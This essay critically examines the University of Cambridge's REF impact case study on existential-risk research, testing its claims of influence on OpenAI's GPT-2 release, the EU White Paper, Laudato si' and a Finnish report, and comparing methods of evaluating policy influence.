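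The University of Cambridge filled in the REF's form for its work on existential risk. The form has suggested limits of 100 words for the summary, 500 for the research, 750 for the effects and ten supporting sources, though Cambridge listed twelve. Under the REF's rules, the research must have made a distinct and material contribution to the effect. But the form has no heading for other causes, and the university chooses which case to submit and who vouches for it.

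A university therefore has good reason to claim as much as it can support with a letter. It doesn't have to mention failures or share credit with another university that claims the same effect. The University of Cambridge lists one researcher's attendance at an invitation-only conference on deterrence as an example of policy impact, with copies of web pages as proof, though attendance is evidence of access rather than impact. The university also submitted the case under philosophy, so it states that philosophers' research made all the effects possible, though it calls the work of an economist, Partha Dasgupta, "particularly notable".

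The REF does give universities a reason to value work with officials, which their appointment panels often neglect, and it makes them publish claims specific enough to check. The best-supported claim in the Cambridge case study concerns the creation of the parliamentary group for future generations. The claims about influence abroad are weaker. Six of the twelve sources are testimonials, but none comes from OpenAI, the European Commission or the Vatican, the three bodies abroad that Cambridge most prominently claims to have influenced.

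### OpenAI's delayed release

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes how criminals and governments might misuse AI within about five years, for example through automated hacking, drone attacks and targeted propaganda. A year later, on 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. The University of Cambridge claims that OpenAI delayed publication "in accordance with the CSER recommendation", referring to its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

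The dates fit the claim of influence, but the wording fits it less well. Brundage and colleagues recommended in general terms that researchers take misuse into account. They only asked whether it might sometimes be right to delay or withhold results, and listed that question for further research "rather than propose a specific solution". In their *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group* (2019), staff at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) described these research areas as containing "recommendations". The case study later called the question "the CSER recommendation", a change that could have happened without anyone deliberately exaggerating.

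Another difficulty is that OpenAI staff helped to write the advice. Three of them, Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, presented the report in OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) and mentioned risk assessment before publication as a possible solution. They added that the company had already spent two years working on its internal policies. Clark and Amodei also co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), with five others, including Miles Brundage, the lead author of the 2018 report, who had worked at Oxford when the report came out. *Better language models* justified the delay by quoting OpenAI's Charter, in which the company had predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. The ideas may have passed from OpenAI into the report as much as the other way round.

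Cambridge was also one contributor among many. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counts 26 authors from 14 institutions for the report. The report lists them in order of contribution, with Shahar Avin of the Cambridge centre second and his three colleagues sixteenth to eighteenth.

The university's source for the claim is a testimonial from a manager at the Partnership on AI, a coalition that later worked with the centre on publication norms. The manager may have known the field well, but Clark or Amodei could have explained why OpenAI withheld the model and whether it would have done so without the report.

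The claim that other laboratories then changed their behaviour has better support. According to a timeline from OpenAI, the company Hugging Face decided not to release the large version of GPT-2, and researchers in Seattle withheld the largest versions of a similar model. But both groups were responding to OpenAI, which released the full model within nine months. Leaks can also undermine this practice. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days into a gradual release.

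The report probably helped people at OpenAI to develop and defend a policy they were already considering. It is less likely that Cambridge changed the company's mind. (In either case the decision was a company's and not a government's.)

### The Commission's White Paper

On 19 February 2020, the European Commission published a White Paper setting out options for regulating AI. The University of Cambridge claims to have had "a significant influence" on the White Paper through two written submissions and extensive discussions with the Commission's expert group.

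In a later reply to the Commission, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk listed their two past submissions, one on the expert group's draft ethics guidelines and one on the White Paper. The second, *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020), came out on 15 June 2020, nearly four months after the White Paper. If these are the two submissions in the case study, one of them responded to the finished White Paper and so cannot have influenced it. It would have been more plausible to claim that this submission influenced the AI law the Commission proposed in April 2021, but universities had to submit their case studies by the end of March.

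Avin and Belfield's earlier submission came early enough to have influenced the White Paper indirectly. It responded to a consultation that closed on 1 February 2019. The expert group published its final guidelines that April, and the Commission drew on them for the White Paper.

To find out, an evaluator would compare the draft guidelines with the final text. Many similarities between the final text and the proposals from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk would not show that the Centre had influenced it, because the Centre acknowledged at the time that the draft already mentioned several of its proposed methods, including codes of conduct, education and public dialogue. The phrase "red teams", meaning groups that deliberately try to break a system, is more promising evidence. Brundage and colleagues had suggested borrowing this practice from computer security, and the phrase appears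 in the final guidelines. The evaluator would still have to check whether it was in the draft, whether any of the roughly 500 other comments suggested it, and whether it had any effect on the White Paper.

The Commission had its own reasons to act. It set up the expert group in June 2018 as part of its AI strategy and because of growing ethical questions about the technology (Smuha, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Other academics were advising it. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, replied to the consultation on the White Paper (GovAI, *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*), and so did a group of European lawyers (University of Vienna, *Response to the European Commission’s Public Consultation on the AI White Paper*, 2020).

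The case study's supporting source is a copy of the advice, which proves that Cambridge sent it. Nobody from the Commission confirms that it had an effect, so "significant" is only the university's opinion.

### The Pope's encyclical

In May 2014 Dasgupta, who chaired the Cambridge centre's management board, co-organised a workshop with the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. The University of Cambridge recounts that he then asked Pope Francis in person to talk about climate change when he addressed the public, and to call on people to take better care of the Earth. A Vatican report based on the workshop followed in April 2015. According to the university, this report "partly informed" *Laudato si'*, the encyclical on the environment that the Pope signed the next month. (An encyclical is a formal letter on the Church's teaching.)

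The order of events supports the modest claim "partly informed". But the Vatican's spokesman said in January 2014, four months before the workshop, that Francis was already drafting a text on ecology, so Dasgupta could have influenced what the Pope wrote about the climate but not his decision to write on the environment. Two earlier popes had also called for protecting the environment, and other scientists had access to Francis. Veerabhadran Ramanathan, a climate scientist who organised the workshop with Dasgupta, has told journalists that he made much the same request.

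The university's source is the encyclical itself, which shows that the Pope wrote about climate change but not who persuaded him. An evaluator could compare its passages on climate science with the Vatican report, though any two summaries of the same science will look alike. Earlier drafts, or an interview with one of the officials who worked on them, would be more useful.

The Cambridge centre's contribution is also unclear. Dasgupta had belonged to the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences since the 1990s, and the centre opened only in 2012. The workshop would very probably have taken place without the centre, though perhaps not without Dasgupta. The university can fairly claim credit for the work of a professor it has employed since 1992, but the workshop is weak evidence that founding a centre on existential risk gets the Pope to listen.

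### Who inspired the Finnish report?

The University of Cambridge also claims to have inspired the Finnish government to commission *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017). The Global Priorities Project, a group linked to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published the report, and the Finnish foreign ministry paid for it. At workshops in Oxford and Helsinki, the project collected more than 100 proposals for reducing existential risk. Over 50 researchers and policymakers helped narrow them to three: rules for research on cooling the planet, international exercises to prepare for engineered pandemics, and more attention from governments to existential risk.

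One of the six authors, Haydn Belfield, joined the Cambridge centre in January 2017. But the report refers to a November 2016 conference on biological weapons as still to come, so he and his co-authors had evidently written much of it before he moved. The several dozen people they thank include three from the Cambridge centre, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Catherine Rhodes and Jaan Tallinn.

Cambridge's claim could still be true, since one group can suggest a report and another can write it. The evidence is a testimonial from a professor of international relations at Tampere University in Finland, who may have known why the ministry wanted the report, but the case study doesn't explain how. In 2018, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had both worked at the Cambridge centre, called the report a notable step in policy without claiming any part in it, though the introduction to a journal issue would be an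 unusual place to claim credit. The Finnish parliament already had a committee for the future, so the government may have needed less prompting than most.

Suppose the report needed an idea from Cambridge, authors from Oxford and money from Helsinki. Each could truthfully claim full credit, because there would have been no report without it, and the three claims would add up to 300 per cent. By the same test, if three epidemiologists give the same advice when one would have been enough, none of them can claim any credit. The REF doesn't require universities' claims to add up to 100 per cent. Recording who did what is more informative than dividing the credit.

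The report's existence also doesn't show that policy changed. Farquhar and colleagues warn that too many reports end up "gathering dust in cabinets", and they thought governments could carry out all their ideas for attracting attention without any tangible result. The university doesn't claim that Finland did anything differently after reading the report.

### Comparing the tools

Evaluators have better tools than the letters and copies of documents in the case study, though each has gaps.

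| Tool | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Testimonial | Someone knew the work and valued it | Other causes, failures, and people nobody asked |
| Citation count in policy documents | The drafters knew of a publication | Private advice, and whether they cited it only to support a decision already taken |
| Text comparison | Officials probably copied words or figures | Ideas that officials rewrote, and sources that both texts share |
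| Interviews | How officials remember their reasons | Reasons they have forgotten or would rather not give |
| Process tracing | Which explanation best fits the records | Conversations that left no record |

Counting citations takes the least work of these methods, but the results are the easiest to misread. The University of Cambridge notes that a House of Lords committee and a group led by the US Department of Homeland Security both cited the 2018 report on malicious AI. The citations were in footnotes 9 and 3. A count would treat these two footnotes the same as two laws based on the report, so somebody has to read the pages around each citation.

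Process tracing takes the most work. The evaluator lists the rival explanations for a decision, works out what evidence each would have left, and then looks for it. Suppose she starts from the one-in-seven chance in the example above, which is odds of 1 to 6, that the academics made the difference. She looks for an email in which the minister's office asks for their figures the night before the decision. She expects to find one in 60 per cent of the cases where the academics made the difference, and in 10 per cent of the others. If she finds it, the odds become

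1/6 × 60/10 = 1

or even, so the probability has risen from 14 to 50 per cent. If she has all the emails and finds nothing, the odds become 1/6 × 40/90, and the probability falls to about 7 per cent. The 60 and the 10 are her own judgments, but she has to state them, and a colleague who disagrees can try other numbers.

This method only works well with access to the government's files. The Covid-19 inquiry could demand emails such as the one Neil Ferguson sent to Downing Street. A researcher can make a freedom of information request, but the government can refuse to release advice on policies it is still developing, and it normally keeps its files closed for 20 years.

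Confidential influence mostly goes uncounted. An academic on secondment who corrects one line of a secret plan can't cite the plan, and her manager may not be free to write a letter about her correction. Universities can submit confidential case studies to the REF's assessors, but nobody else can learn from them. Studies of influence will therefore tend to overrate academics who publish and give interviews, and underrate the advisers closest to the decision.

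None of these tools tests whether the advice was good, so an evaluator can trace the influence correctly and still miss the harm. British ministers followed their scientists' advice in delaying the first lockdown of 2020. Those scientists had a great deal of influence by every measure in the table, but the inquiry later concluded that their advice had been wrong. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on fast.ai the day after OpenAI's announcement, set out a case for releasing GPT-2. If that case was right, the decision Cambridge claims credit for was also a mistake.

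A policy success in one department can cause harm in others. Farquhar and colleagues point out that once a government appoints somebody to think about future generations, other departments may feel they no longer need to. An evaluator who checked only whether the government had created the post would count it as a success for the academics who proposed it. To detect the harm, she would also have to check whether the transport and energy departments had stopped doing their own long-term assessments.
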